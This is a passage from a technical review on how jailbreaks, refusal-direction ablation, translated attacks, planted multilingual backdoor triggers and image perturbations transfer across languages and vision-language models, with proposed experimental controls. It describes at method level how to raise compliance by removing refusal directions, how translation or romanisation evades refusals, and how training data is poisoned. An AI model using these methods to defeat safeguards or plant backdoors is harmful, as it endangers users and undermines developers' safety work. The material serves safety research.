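### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only one of the original 14 languages with very limited resources for language technology. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) therefore added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik (closely related to Persian). On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, baseline compliance was 4.9% in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

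These differences make the raw results hard to compare. An intervention can raise compliance by 95 percentage points in English but by only 8 in Tajik. Ivanova therefore used normalised transfer, the share of the available room that an intervention fills:

$$\Delta=\frac{c_{\text{after}}-c_{\text{baseline}}}{1-c_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Removing the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 99.8%, which gives

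$$\Delta=\frac{0.998-0.247}{1-0.247}\approx 1.00$$

Removing the Bashkir direction while the model read Bashkir lowered compliance from 87.9% to 72.2%:

$$\Delta=\frac{0.722-0.879}{1-0.879}\approx -1.30$$

The table gives compliance after removing each direction, with normalised transfer in brackets.

| Direction removed | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
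| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.25) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.91) |
| Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

Raw compliance rates can overstate or understate transfer. The unmodified model complied with 92.0% of Tajik requests, so the 84.6% rate after removing the Bashkir direction is a decrease, not evidence of successful transfer. Removing the English direction raised compliance in Bashkir by only 10 points, but this eliminated about four-fifths of the refusals that the unmodified model still made.

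Normalising turns a small error in the compliance rate into a large error in $\Delta$ when there is little room above the baseline. For the Tajik direction on Tajik prompts, the 95% interval for compliance runs from 89.9% to 94.1%, which corresponds to a $\Delta$ from about −0.26 to 0.26, even if we treat the baseline as exact. The Belarusian direction's 0.13 on Bashkir is likewise compatible with no effect. Negative values are also on a different scale from positive ones, and the value of −1.30 describes a fall of less than a fifth in compliance.

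Ivanova concludes that directions from English and Belarusian transfer broadly, while those from Bashkir and Tajik fail to change refusal reliably in any language. The table supports the first claim better than the second. The Tajik direction produced 63% of the possible change in refusals in Belarusian and 30% in English, and both effects are far larger than the statistical uncertainty. It probably contains part of the shared refusal direction, mixed with much else. Its lack of effect in Tajik may be partly due to how few refusals were left to remove.

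Removing the Bashkir direction led to more refusals in Bashkir, the opposite of what removing a refusal direction should do. It may never have been a refusal direction, so its failure in English is not evidence that English and Bashkir use different refusal mechanisms.

The way researchers compute these directions makes such failures likely. If the model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts includes whatever leads to refusal. If it answers nearly all of them, as in Bashkir, the difference may mostly reflect the prompts' subject matter. When the model rarely refuses, it is also hard to tell which candidate direction removes the most refusal.

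The choice of layer may matter too. Ivanova compared the directions at layer 30, where the Bashkir and English directions were at right angles. Those two were most similar at around layers 35 to 40, while the Tajik and English directions were most similar at around layers 20 to 25.

The English direction is a better test of whether Bashkir and Tajik use the same mechanism, because it clearly works in English. Removing it eliminated most of the remaining refusals in both languages. Adding it reduced compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Results were similar for Yoruba in the earlier experiments on Gemma 2 9B, where removing the direction raised compliance from 57% to 87% ($\Delta \approx 0.70$) and adding it lowered compliance from 58% to 28%. The refusal mechanism seems to be available in all three languages, although harmful requests in those languages rarely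 activate it.

Some of the high baselines may be exaggerated because Ivanova counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as compliance, even if the model misunderstood the request. In Belarusian, baseline compliance was about 24% but the attack success rate was only 16%. The prompts were machine translations checked by Ivanova, who knows Russian, Turkish and Farsi but isn't a native speaker of any of them. All the results come from one model released in 2024.

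Newer models are often much safer in such languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports tests of open models in which attacks translated into Belarusian succeeded 0.3% of the time on gpt-oss, 0.5% on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and 5.1% on a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, but 19.2% on a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. The prompts differ from Ivanova's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but baselines this low would leave plenty of room to measure transfer.

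### When the attack itself is translated

Translating a complete attack tests more of the model at once, because the model has to understand the disguise as well as the request. Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026), in *PHANTOM*, translated the text of attacks that combine an image with a written prompt and tried them on nine models. Their results for Turkish include versions in which they translated only the harmful parts of the text. Seven of the nine models were:

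| Model | Original attacks | All text in Turkish | Harmful parts in Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.5% | 69.1% | 55.8% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 45.7% | 57.6% | 53.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 80.2% | 82.8% | 84.8% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 84.4% | 62.0% | 80.2% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 67.7% | 21.6% | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 60.4% | 14.1% | 32.1% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-13b | 57.2% | 17.6% | 36.4% |

Translating the attacks fully into Turkish made them more successful on five of the nine models and less successful on four, so an average would describe neither group. Poor comprehension of Turkish probably caused the large drops, since leaving most of the text untranslated restored part of the success on all four models.

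The increases are harder to interpret. A translated attack can succeed more often because the attack is stronger in the new language or because the model refuses less in that language even without an attack. Suppose Gemma gave harmful answers to 5% of plain requests in the original language and 30% in Turkish. The original attack's 45.7% success rate would then give a normalised transfer of 0.43, and the Turkish attack's 57.6% would give 0.39. The attack would be slightly weaker in Turkish, even though its success rate rose by 12 points. The comparison by Gallivanone and colleagues doesn't include plain requests in each language, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

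Small changes in how a harmful request is translated can greatly affect whether a model refuses it, even when nothing disguises the request. When Ifebi and colleagues translated harmful requests into Hindi, Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 15% of them. That rose to 48% when they translated the requests back into English and then into Hindi again, and it was 99% when they wrote the Hindi in Latin letters. Some of the 99% may be confused replies, because the researchers counted any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack and checked for incoherent answers using only features such as language and length. Still, the language and the intended meaning were the same in all three versions, so different results in two languages needn't be caused by a difference between the languages.

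An attack's success also depends on who writes it. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, people conversing in languages such as Afrikaans obtained harmful answers 75.8% of the time, compared with 59.8% for automatically translated prompts. Part of this gap may come from the people's better tactics rather than their better language.

### Trigger words planted during training

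Backdoors can help researchers separate the effect of an attack's meaning from the effect of its tokens. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds examples to a model's training data that pair a trigger, such as a certain word or sentence, with a chosen response. The model then behaves normally unless the trigger appears. If the examples are all in one or two languages, researchers can test whether the trigger, translated or unchanged, also works in other languages.

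He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TuBA*, planted backdoors in the multilingual model BLOOM by changing 20% of its Spanish and Indonesian training examples. One trigger was a harmless sentence, translated into each test language, at the end of an instruction. Another was the topic of sport, with no fixed wording. The triggered response was either a short, fixed piece of English hate speech or a refusal in the language of the instruction.

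| Trigger and response | French | Chinese | Russian | Japanese | German | Korean | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated sentence, fixed English response | 98.7% | 92.3% | 46.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Sport, fixed English response | 100% | 94.5% | 57.0% | 98.5% | 78.0% | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Sport, refusal in the instruction's language | 60.0% | 77.0% | 6.0% | 2.5% | 46.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |

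The Chinese version of the sentence shares no words with the Spanish or Indonesian version, so its success is good evidence that the trigger's meaning carried over. It could also mean that the model reacts to any extra sentence at the end of an instruction, which one could check by adding a different sentence. The topic trigger isn't open to this objection. It even worked in Japanese, where the translated sentence mostly failed. An instruction about sport may contain many words related to the topic, which gives the model more chances to recognize it in a language it knows poorly. (The researchers attribute the weak results in the last five languages to their absence from BLOOM's original training data.)

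The bottom row shows how much the result depends on the response. With the same topic as the trigger, the backdoor worked on 98.5% of Japanese instructions when the model had to respond with fixed English words, but on 2.5% when it had to write a refusal in Japanese. The model could evidently recognize the topic in Japanese, so the second backdoor probably failed later, as the model produced its answer.

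In another version, He and colleagues kept the trigger sentence in English whatever the language of the instruction. On average, the English trigger worked more than 95% of the time for the two kinds of fixed or English response and for inserting a brand name, about 35 percentage points more than translated triggers. But when the model was supposed to refuse in the language of the instruction, it mostly refused in Spanish or Indonesian, the languages of the altered examples. With translated triggers, it usually refused in the right language. Keeping the exact tokens therefore made the learned response transfer more reliably but adapt less to the language of the instruction.

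The gap between meaning and tokens may shrink as models improve. After similar training on altered French or Chinese examples, translated triggers worked in GPT-4o more than 99% of the time, averaged across 12 languages.

He and colleagues also found that when a backdoor worked in a new language, the activations at the end of the instruction were closer to those for the altered languages than when it failed. This is weak evidence that the trigger has a shared representation. Activations at the end of a prompt tend to reflect what the model will do, and when the backdoor worked, the model was about to give the same kind of response as in the altered languages.

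Keeping the tokens the same doesn't guarantee transfer either. In *Char-mander 2 Use mBackdoor!*, Beniwal, Panda and colleagues (2025) trained three models to rate how toxic a text is, and planted a backdoor that made a single word, the same in every language, change the rating. In Aya Expanse 8B, a backdoor triggered by a company name worked on 54% to 98% of texts in the language it was planted in, but on no more than about 3% in any other. In Llama 3.1 8B, a backdoor planted in Portuguese worked on 93% of German texts and 71% of Spanish ones, but on less than 1% of Hindi ones.

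Transfer also depended on how much of the training data was altered. In a Gemma model with a rare pair of letters as the trigger, a backdoor planted in English worked on 83% to 100% of texts in the other five languages when 3.3% of the data was altered, but on less than 3% of them when the share rose to 4.2%. Perhaps the additional examples let the model learn that the trigger counts only in English text. The tokens and their meaning were the same in both cases, so the failure at 4.2% can't show that the model lacks a shared representation of the trigger.

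A model can learn a trigger that consists only of a change of language. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CL-Attack*, planted backdoors that respond to the order of languages in a prompt, with success rates of nearly 100%. For example, an English instruction followed by Chinese content might activate such a backdoor, while the same text in one language would not (*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, 2026). Translating the whole prompt into one language can therefore disable this attack without changing the prompt's meaning.

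A trigger's meaning or its tokens can carry over between languages, and which one does depends on the model and the training. All these backdoors were trained in deliberately, so they show which connections a model can learn to make across languages. A jailbreak that exploits a weakness nobody planted may work through quite different connections.

### An experiment that seems to be missing

The most direct test would be to search for nonsense suffixes that work on English requests, add them unchanged to translations of those requests, and measure how far each suffix moves the model's activations along the refusal direction in each language. Ball and colleagues made such measurements for transfer between requests, but no published study appears to have made them for transfer between languages.

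Two findings suggest that such suffixes will transfer. Models use nearly the same refusal direction in all the safety-aligned languages, and Ben-Tov and colleagues found that suffixes work mainly by displacing the request's influence just before the answer begins. If that is right, the language of the request shouldn't matter much. If a suffix failed to transfer, the measurements would help explain why. If it moved the activations just as far in Swahili as in English and the model still refused, refusal in Swahili would have to depend on something besides the shared direction. If it hardly moved them, the Swahili text before it had probably changed how the model processed the suffix, and the failure wouldn't show whether the refusal mechanism is shared.

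## Image attacks on models that read images and text

A translated request still reaches a model as text, but an image enters through a different input path. An attack on that path can succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to how the model represents meaning.

In most open models that read both images and text, the route has three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, typically one for each small patch. A connector, often a network of only a few layers, converts them into lists of the same length as the language model's embeddings. The language model then processes these together with the embeddings of the text. For an image $x$ and a text $t$,

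$$\text{answer} = L\big(C(E(x)),\, t\big)$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $C$ the connector and $L$ the language model. Developers usually take $E$ and $L$ from existing models, then train $C$ and $L$ together on questions about pictures. This is much cheaper than training a model on images and text from the start, as developers do for most of the largest commercial models.

An attacker can therefore act in several places. A text attack bypasses $E$ and $C$, while a change to the pixels passes through all three parts. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also change the output of $C$ directly, and anyone can put written words in the picture. If an image attack works in two conditions, the cause could be anything the conditions share along this route, including the encoder, which comes well before any concept in the language model.

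### Written words in pictures

Attacks that use written words are called typographic attacks, and they need no search program. Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) described them in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study of CLIP. CLIP consists of an image encoder $E_I$ and a text encoder $E_T$, which its developers trained to give similar outputs for a picture and its caption. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with a short text $t_c$ for each possible label $c$ and chooses the closest:

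$$\hat c = \arg\max_c \;\cos\big(E_I(x),\, E_T(t_c)\big)$$

When the researchers stuck a piece of paper labeled "iPod" to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They also found individual units in the image encoder that each responded to a single concept in different forms. One responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and pictures of Spider-Man.

This is good evidence that CLIP represents some written words and the things they name in a similar way by the end of the image encoder. It is weaker evidence about how the encoder produces that similarity. Captions on the web often repeat words that are visible in the picture, so learning to read would help CLIP match pictures to captions. A unit that responds to both a written word and the thing it names could therefore be combining the results of two separate processes.

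Later work suggests that CLIP reads words and recognizes objects through partly separate processes. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP*, traced the effect of typographic attacks to certain attention heads in the later half of the encoder. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between positions. Switching these heads off made CLIP less vulnerable to misleading words but hardly affected how well it recognized ordinary pictures. If reading a word and recognizing an object used all the same components, switching off the heads should have impaired both. The success of a typographic attack is therefore evidence that words and objects share a representation near the encoder's output, but not that CLIP processes them in the same way.

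### Image jailbreaks that worked on only one model

CLIP is also the vision encoder in many models that answer questions about pictures. Attacks transfer between image classifiers, and text jailbreaks transfer between language models, so one might expect image jailbreaks to transfer between models that read both images and text.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether image attacks transfer between more than 40 open models. Most belonged to the Prismatic suite, whose models combine different encoders and language models. They looked for a single image that would make a model give useful answers to many different harmful requests, and optimized the pixels without trying to keep the image similar to any photograph.

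The researchers attacked 30 of the models one at a time. Every image worked on the model it was optimized against, usually after fewer than 500 steps, but hardly ever affected another model. Sharing a vision encoder, a language model or the same kind of safety training made no difference. They then optimized images against three groups of eight models. Each image worked on all eight models in its group and on none outside it. Attacking eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one.

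The attacks worked well on their source models, so weakness there can't explain why they failed to transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues then tested almost identical models to find out how similar two models must be for an image jailbreak to transfer. Four models started with the same encoder, language model and connector weights, but three received extra training data. An image built on the fourth, the source, raised the harmfulness score of the other models' answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source itself. If the source also started at 15%, between a third and two-thirds of the effect transferred.

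Training the same model further also weakened the attack. An image built on a model after one pass through its training data scored about 87.5% on that model. After the model had made three passes, the same image scored about 40% on it, against a baseline of about 30%.

A further comparison suggests that the connector affects whether attacks transfer. Some developers train the connector alone before training it with the language model, while others train both together from the start. Images built on a model trained in one stage had no effect on a version trained in two stages, although both had started with the same encoder, language model and connector. The main difference is that the two-stage version's connector had already changed before the language model began to adapt to it. Even an image built on eight close relatives of the two-stage model at once didn't work on it, whereas the same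 method gave nearly the maximum score on the other targets.

This shows that sharing an encoder and a starting point is not enough for an image jailbreak to transfer. It doesn't completely isolate the connector's effect, because the two language models also ended up with different weights.

### Text attacks, image attacks and the connector

Gupta and colleagues offered an explanation based on the difference between input-space and representation-space attacks. Every language model receives text as words, but it receives an image only after the connector has turned it into numbers, and each model has its own connector. They therefore argue that an image jailbreak behaves more like a direct change to a model's activations than a change to its input.

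To test the part about text, the researchers searched for nonsense suffixes on pairs of Prismatic models, then tried each suffix on the 14 other models in a set of 16. The success rate for the same attack varied from 0% to 100% of requests across those other models. Suffixes seemed to transfer better to models with the same language model as the source. The vision encoder made little or no difference, as expected, because the tests used no images.

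The image experiment compared the models' activations on 100 small photographs at three points: after the encoder, after the connector and at the end of the language model. After the connector, no two models had similar activations. By the last layer, models built on the same language model had similar activations again.

The researchers then bypassed the encoder and connector. They took the connector's output for an image and optimized those numbers to jailbreak the language model. These attacks transferred to other models, which suggests that whatever stops ordinary image jailbreaks from transferring lies before the language model.

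The attack transferred even though it changes activations at exactly the point where the models' activations were dissimilar, which by the researchers' own account should have made it fail. But the researchers measured that dissimilarity by comparing where each connector puts ordinary photographs. Whether the attack works depends on how the language model responds to the numbers it receives, whatever picture they came from. Two models with very different connectors can respond in the same way if their language models are closely related. Many Prismatic models use either Llama 2 or Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and soft prompts also transferred between variants of one language model.

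An attack that alters the vectors coming out of the connector is, in effect, a soft prompt that starts from an image. There may be no image that would produce the altered vectors, so the attack's success doesn't show that a transferable image jailbreak exists.

Treating images as representation-space attacks is also a problem because pixels are part of a model's input. The theorem by Gupta and colleagues implies that any change to the input transfers perfectly between two models that compute the same function. If an image jailbreak fails to transfer, the two models must respond differently to that image, even if they describe ordinary photographs similarly. This is quite plausible, since developers train connectors on ordinary pictures, and nothing in that training makes two connectors agree on optimized noise. The failure is then evidence about inputs that training hardly covered. It doesn't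 show whether the models share concepts such as harm, or even whether they represent ordinary pictures alike.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggested another cause, which is that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about $10^{104}$ possible values. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has

$$256^{\,512\times 512\times 3} \approx 10^{1{,}900{,}000}.$$

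With so many possible images, the search may easily find one that works because of details specific to one model, or to eight. This could be part of the explanation, but attacks on image classifiers also choose from an enormous number of possible images, and they often transfer. The attack's goal probably matters too. An attack on a classifier only has to move the image over one boundary, whereas a jailbreak image has to make a language model write a series of answers that it would otherwise refuse to give.

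### Image attacks that do transfer

The difference in goals helps explain why these attacks failed while others succeeded. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that image perturbations built on open models also misled commercial models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. The perturbations led the models to describe or interpret a picture as the attacker chose, for example by treating something dangerous as safe.

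This limits the negative result without contradicting it. Gupta and colleagues point out that successful transfer studies had usually set an easier goal than theirs. Some studies tried to produce a particular output instead of making a model comply with any request. Others made the model's language more toxic in general, or used pictures with meaningful content instead of optimized noise. Schaeffer and colleagues also state that they were largely unable to find transferable attacks, and they don't claim that such attacks are impossible.

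Some image attacks do transfer between these models, but an optimized image that overrides a model's refusals on many requests has proved hard to transfer. To change what a model reports seeing, an attacker may only have to mislead the vision encoder, and encoders trained on similar pictures and captions may share weaknesses, as classifiers do. An image that overrides refusals has to produce numbers that a particular connector will turn into something like an instruction for a particular language model.

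### Captions that fail in every language

An image attack can also be transferred between languages within one model. The picture stays the same, and only the language of the question and answer changes. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested this on PALO in ten languages and PARROT in six. Both models use CLIP as their encoder and learned to describe pictures in multiple languages mostly from translated training examples.

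The researchers took 500 photographs from each of two collections and chose a source language for each attack. They changed every pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels to make the correct caption in that language as unlikely as possible. They then asked the model to describe the altered photograph in each language, and another language model compared each answer with correct captions in the same language.

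Image perturbations built with captions in any one language made captions worse in all the others. Even those built with Bengali captions worsened captions in English and French. The researchers concluded that the weakness lies in a representation the languages share, not in how the model produces text in each language.

If an image attack works across languages, the simplest inference is that it must act on something the languages share. The first thing they share is the image. In these models, the image encoder receives no information about the language of the question, so its output is the same whether the question is in Bengali or French. If that output no longer describes the photograph, the caption will be wrong in every language.

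If someone smeared grease on a camera lens and then asked a French speaker and a Bengali speaker to describe its photographs, both would do badly, and we would learn nothing about whether French and Bengali speakers have the same concepts.

One published example fits this explanation well. The original photograph shows a man holding a blue shirt at the back of a yellow taxi. After an attack built with Chinese captions, the model described an elderly woman riding a bicycle on the back of a large car. It wrote this description in fluent Chinese, so its ability to write the language seems to have been intact.

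### Evidence that the damage starts in the encoder

A second study by the same researchers provides a better test, though they designed it to study defences and used only English. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) built several models by combining one language model, Vicuna 7B, with different vision encoders. The encoders included the ordinary CLIP; FARE, an adversarially trained version of CLIP; and AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, two larger encoders adversarially trained on a huge set of images and captions.

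They built perturbations on each model and tested them on the others. The table shows the captions' CIDEr scores, which measure how closely the wording matches captions written by people. A higher score means a better caption.

| Model used to build the attack | CLIP | FARE | AdvXL-H | AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 126.5 | 117.9 | 108.4 | 110.4 |
| CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 | 108.4 | 109.8 |
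| FARE | 44.9 | 19.1 | 105.3 | 104.6 |
| AdvXL-H | 111.8 | 96.6 | 44.1 | 95.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 113.8 | 100.2 | 93.1 | 46.6 |

Most of these attacks did little damage to models with a different encoder. If they worked mainly through the language model, they should have transferred between all four models. The strongest transfer was from FARE to CLIP, the encoder that FARE was made from.

The low scores for transfer to FARE and the AdvXL models are partly due to their adversarial training, which makes them hard to attack by any method. The CLIP column is more informative because the CLIP model is very easy to damage. An attack built on the CLIP model itself reduced its score by 98%. Attacks built on the two AdvXL models more than halved those models' own scores but reduced the CLIP model's score by only 10% to 12%, even though all three share a language model.

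Attacks made using AdvXL-H lowered the AdvXL-G model's caption score by 14% and the FARE model's by 18%. These scores don't support Malik and colleagues' claim that attacks transfer strongly between the two AdvXL encoders. Although the results show that a shared language model isn't enough for transfer, they don't show that encoders from the same family always share weaknesses.

Other tests in the encoder study also locate the damage early in the model. The researchers compared the connector's outputs for original and attacked images. With the CLIP encoder, the average cosine similarity was 0.53, so the outputs already differed considerably before the language model processed them. Adding random noise to the attacked images raised the similarity to 0.71 and restored much of the caption quality. With a robust encoder, in a model that had also received adversarial training, the similarity was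 about 0.95 with or without noise. Because these measurements were taken after the connector, they can't separate its contribution from the encoder's.

In another test, the researchers gave a single model two encoders. Under attack, the model's captions scored 75.6 with AdvXL-G alone, 8.4 with CLIP alone, and 10.9 with both. One weak encoder was evidently enough for the attack to work, even alongside a robust one.

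The researchers tested whether the language model could learn to handle damaged features by adversarially training it and the connector while leaving an ordinary CLIP encoder unchanged. Average caption scores on normal images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and under the strongest attack they fell to zero. The same kind of training helped when the encoder was already robust. It may have failed with the ordinary encoder because the attacked CLIP features no longer contained enough information about the picture, but there could be other reasons.

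Given these results, attacks most likely transfer between languages in PALO and PARROT because they cause damage before the language model processes the input. This isn't proven, because the researchers never tested transfer between models with the same encoder but different language models. Schaeffer and colleagues did test such pairs, and their jailbreaks failed to transfer, but a jailbreak requires much more than a damaged description. The results also don't count against shared concepts. Patching experiments give good evidence that languages share concepts inside a model, but an attack that changes the picture's description before it reaches the language model adds no evidence about those concepts.

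### Why the source language still matters

The language of the captions affected the strength of the attacks. In the multilingual study, Malik and colleagues built perturbations with captions in different languages and tested all of them on English captions. Perturbations built with English captions did the most damage. Those built with other languages the models knew well, such as Chinese, also did considerable damage, but those built with lower-resource languages did less.

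The source language could affect how well the search finds damaging changes even if the damage itself occurs only in the encoder, because the search works backward from the caption through the language model and connector to the pixels. If a model writes Bengali poorly, the probability it assigns to a Bengali caption may depend only weakly on what is in the picture, and the search then gets little guidance about which pixels to change.

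Results for longer descriptions fit this explanation. When the researchers used detailed answers to questions about pictures instead of short captions, perturbations from different languages were about equally effective on PALO. They suggest that longer texts give the search more tokens to use. But on PARROT, whose language model had been trained mainly on English and Chinese, perturbations from those two languages were still the most effective. Descriptions in those languages also degraded the most, perhaps partly because they were better to begin with and so could get worse by more.

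A more demanding experiment would search for a perturbation that spoils Chinese captions but leaves English ones intact. The encoder's output would be the same for both languages, so a successful attack would have to exploit a difference in how the language model uses that output in each. If a thorough search found no such perturbation, that would be some evidence that the model uses the same information about the picture in both languages.

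The multilingual study also tests image jailbreaks, each built with harmful sentences in one language and tested with prompts in that same language. The images produced unsafe answers in every language tested, including Urdu and Bengali. The study presents this as further evidence of transfer between languages, but the experiment doesn't show whether an image built in one language would work in another.

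### Safety by failure

Malik and colleagues then tested the models without optimized images. They translated 1,680 harmful questions into 12 languages and asked them in two ways. In one, the question was written as text, with a plain black image. In the other, the harmful words appeared in the image, and the text only asked the model to follow or describe them.

With ordinary text, PALO and PARROT gave unsafe answers to between 24% and 33% of questions in languages they knew well, such as English, Spanish, French and Chinese. PALO's rate was 6% in Bengali and 4% in Urdu. These figures alone don't show that PALO was safer in Bengali than in English.

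But PALO rarely refused the Bengali and Urdu questions either. Many of its answers described things that were not in the picture, repeated the same phrase or went off topic. The researchers call this "safety-by-failure", because the model avoided harmful answers only by failing to understand the questions. Their scoring counted meaningless answers as safe, so the scores alone would hide this problem.

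For comparison, they tested Qwen3-VL, whose developers had included several languages at every stage of its training.

| | PALO | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Question as text: unsafe answers in English | 24% to 33% | 3% |
| Question as text: unsafe answers in Bengali | 6% | 16% |
| Words in the picture: unsafe answers | Up to 35% for English words; 0% to 4% for Bengali, Hindi and Urdu words | 5% to 16% |
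| Words in the picture: refusals | Near zero for words in non-English scripts | 4% to 21% |

When the questions were given as text, the order of the languages was reversed. Qwen3-VL was safest in English and least safe in Bengali, followed by Hindi at 13%, probably because it understood the questions in all these languages but had learned to refuse more reliably in English. This agrees with the results for refusal directions, where models often recognized harm in a language without refusing.

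The researchers conclude that Qwen3-VL's safety is genuine and that training on translated examples alone produces only an appearance of safety. The text results support the first claim fairly well, but the evidence is weaker for words in pictures. The highest unsafe rate and the highest refusal rate add up to only 37%, so at least 63% of answers were neither unsafe nor refusals in every combination of languages. Some of these may have been sensible, harmless replies, but others may have come from a failure to read the words. Qwen3-VL also has a newer and stronger language model than PALO, so we can't attribute the difference between them only to when they learned their languages.

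It is also unclear which part of PALO and PARROT fails. Malik and colleagues suggest that the vision encoder can't read scripts such as Bengali, which would explain why harmful words in those scripts had almost no effect. But when they kept the words in the picture unchanged and asked the accompanying question in English, unsafe answers became more common in several languages. The encoder's output was the same as before, so in those cases at least some of the words must have been readable, and part of the earlier failure must have come from the language model's poor understanding of the question.

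## Controls a transfer test needs

When harmful words in a picture had no effect, the cause could have been either the image encoder or the language model. Most transfer tests leave this kind of ambiguity unresolved. A study designed to find where an attack acts would use a single model, vary encoding and meaning separately, and specify in advance which results would count against each explanation.

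### Crossing encoding with meaning

The invented attack from earlier wraps a harmful request in a fictional story. Translating it into Swahili changes the encoding and keeps the meaning. The experimenter also needs to change the meaning while keeping the encoding, which is harder. One way is to edit as few English words as possible so that the text no longer describes fiction but still makes the same request. Translating the edited text into Swahili as well gives the experimenter all four versions.

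| Version | If the attack acts on a shared feature | If it acts on surface encoding |
|---|---|---|
| English story | Works | Works |
| Swahili story | Works | Fails |
| English near-copy | Fails | Works |
| Swahili near-copy | Fails | Fails |

Ordinary transfer tests use only the first two rows, but the near-copies can reveal other possibilities. If all four versions work, the model may refuse less whenever a request comes with a lot of surrounding text, regardless of topic. If only the English story works, the attack may need both its wording and its meaning. A surface attack could fail on a near-copy because the edit happened to remove a word it needed, so the experimenter should make several near-copies that change different words.

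Suppose the study gives these results for 100 requests in each language. All the figures are invented.

| Version | Harmful answers without the attack | Harmful answers with it | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| English story | 5% | 80% | 0.79 |
| Swahili story | 20% | 60% | 0.50 |
| English near-copy | 5% | 15% | 0.11 |
| Swahili near-copy | 20% | 24% | 0.05 |

The last column is the increase divided by the largest increase possible from the baseline. In English, the story produced harmful answers to 75 of the 95 requests that had not received one before (0.79), and in Swahili to 40 of 80 (0.50). Dividing 0.50 by 0.79 gives about 63%, the share of the effect that carries over to Swahili. Dividing the raw success rates gives 75%, and dividing the increases in percentage points gives 53%. Because these figures differ, the experimenter should choose the measure before seeing the results.

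With 100 requests in each language, the 95% interval for the 63% runs from about 50% to 81%, if we treat the two sets of results as independent. With 1,000 in each, it would run from about 59% to 68%.

The near-copies had little effect in either language, so the attack depends mostly on the story's meaning. But the attack lost more than a third of its effect when the story was translated, which shouldn't happen if it acts only on a feature shared by both languages.

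### What partial transfer can mean

The 63% could be an average over attacks that transfer differently. If the experimenter tried many stories of equal strength, perhaps 63% of them kept their whole effect in Swahili and the rest lost all of it. The stories that transferred would then act on a shared feature, and the rest on English wording. Reporting the results for each story separately would show whether this happened.

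Alternatively, every story might work by two routes, one through its meaning and one through English phrases that happen to weaken refusals. Only the first is available in Swahili, where it works on 50% of the requests. If the routes succeed or fail independently, the English phrases must work on a share $s$ of requests that satisfies

$$1-(1-0.50)(1-s)=0.79,$$

which gives $s = 0.58$. The route that depends on English would be the stronger of the two, even though 63% of the effect carried over. The share that transfers is therefore not the share of the mechanism that the languages have in common.

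Third, the languages might share the feature only partly, for example because their directions for "fiction" overlap without coinciding. This is easy to confuse with a fully shared feature that the Swahili story activates more weakly. To tell them apart, the experimenter could record how the English story changes the activations for a request, then add the same change while the model reads the plain request in Swahili. The added change should work about as well as it does in English if the feature is fully shared, but less well if the directions only overlap.

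### Rival explanations

Each of the following can produce a misleading transfer rate, even in a crossed design.

| Rival explanation | What it can look like | Control |
|---|---|---|
| High baseline | Transfer, although the model would have complied anyway | Try every request without the attack in each language, and compare requests that the model refuses in both |
| Weak attack | Failure to transfer | Require a minimum success rate in the source condition |
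| No comprehension | Failure to transfer | Give the model harmless requests in the same disguise, and count off-topic answers separately |
| Upstream damage | Transfer through a shared concept | Ask harmless questions about the same input, and bypass or replace the part that may be damaged |
| Overfitting to the source | Failure to transfer | Build the attack on several wordings, and measure its source success on requests not used to build it |
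| A lenient judge | Success in whichever condition the judge grades more generously | Have fluent speakers grade a sample of answers without knowing which involved an attack |

In the invented study, the model already gave harmful answers to 5 requests in English and 20 in Swahili. If the experimenter applies the first control by dropping these separately in each language, the 95 English and 80 Swahili requests that remain are different sets, and the Swahili set may be harder to attack. Keeping only requests that the model refuses in both languages makes the two sets the same.

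Overfitting can distort the result even without a search program. Suppose the experimenter wrote 50 stories and kept the one that did best on the English requests. Part of its 80% score would be luck. If the same story scored 65% on new English requests, its normalised effect there would be 0.63, and the share carried over to Swahili would rise from 63% to 79%.

### Predicting a layer and intervening

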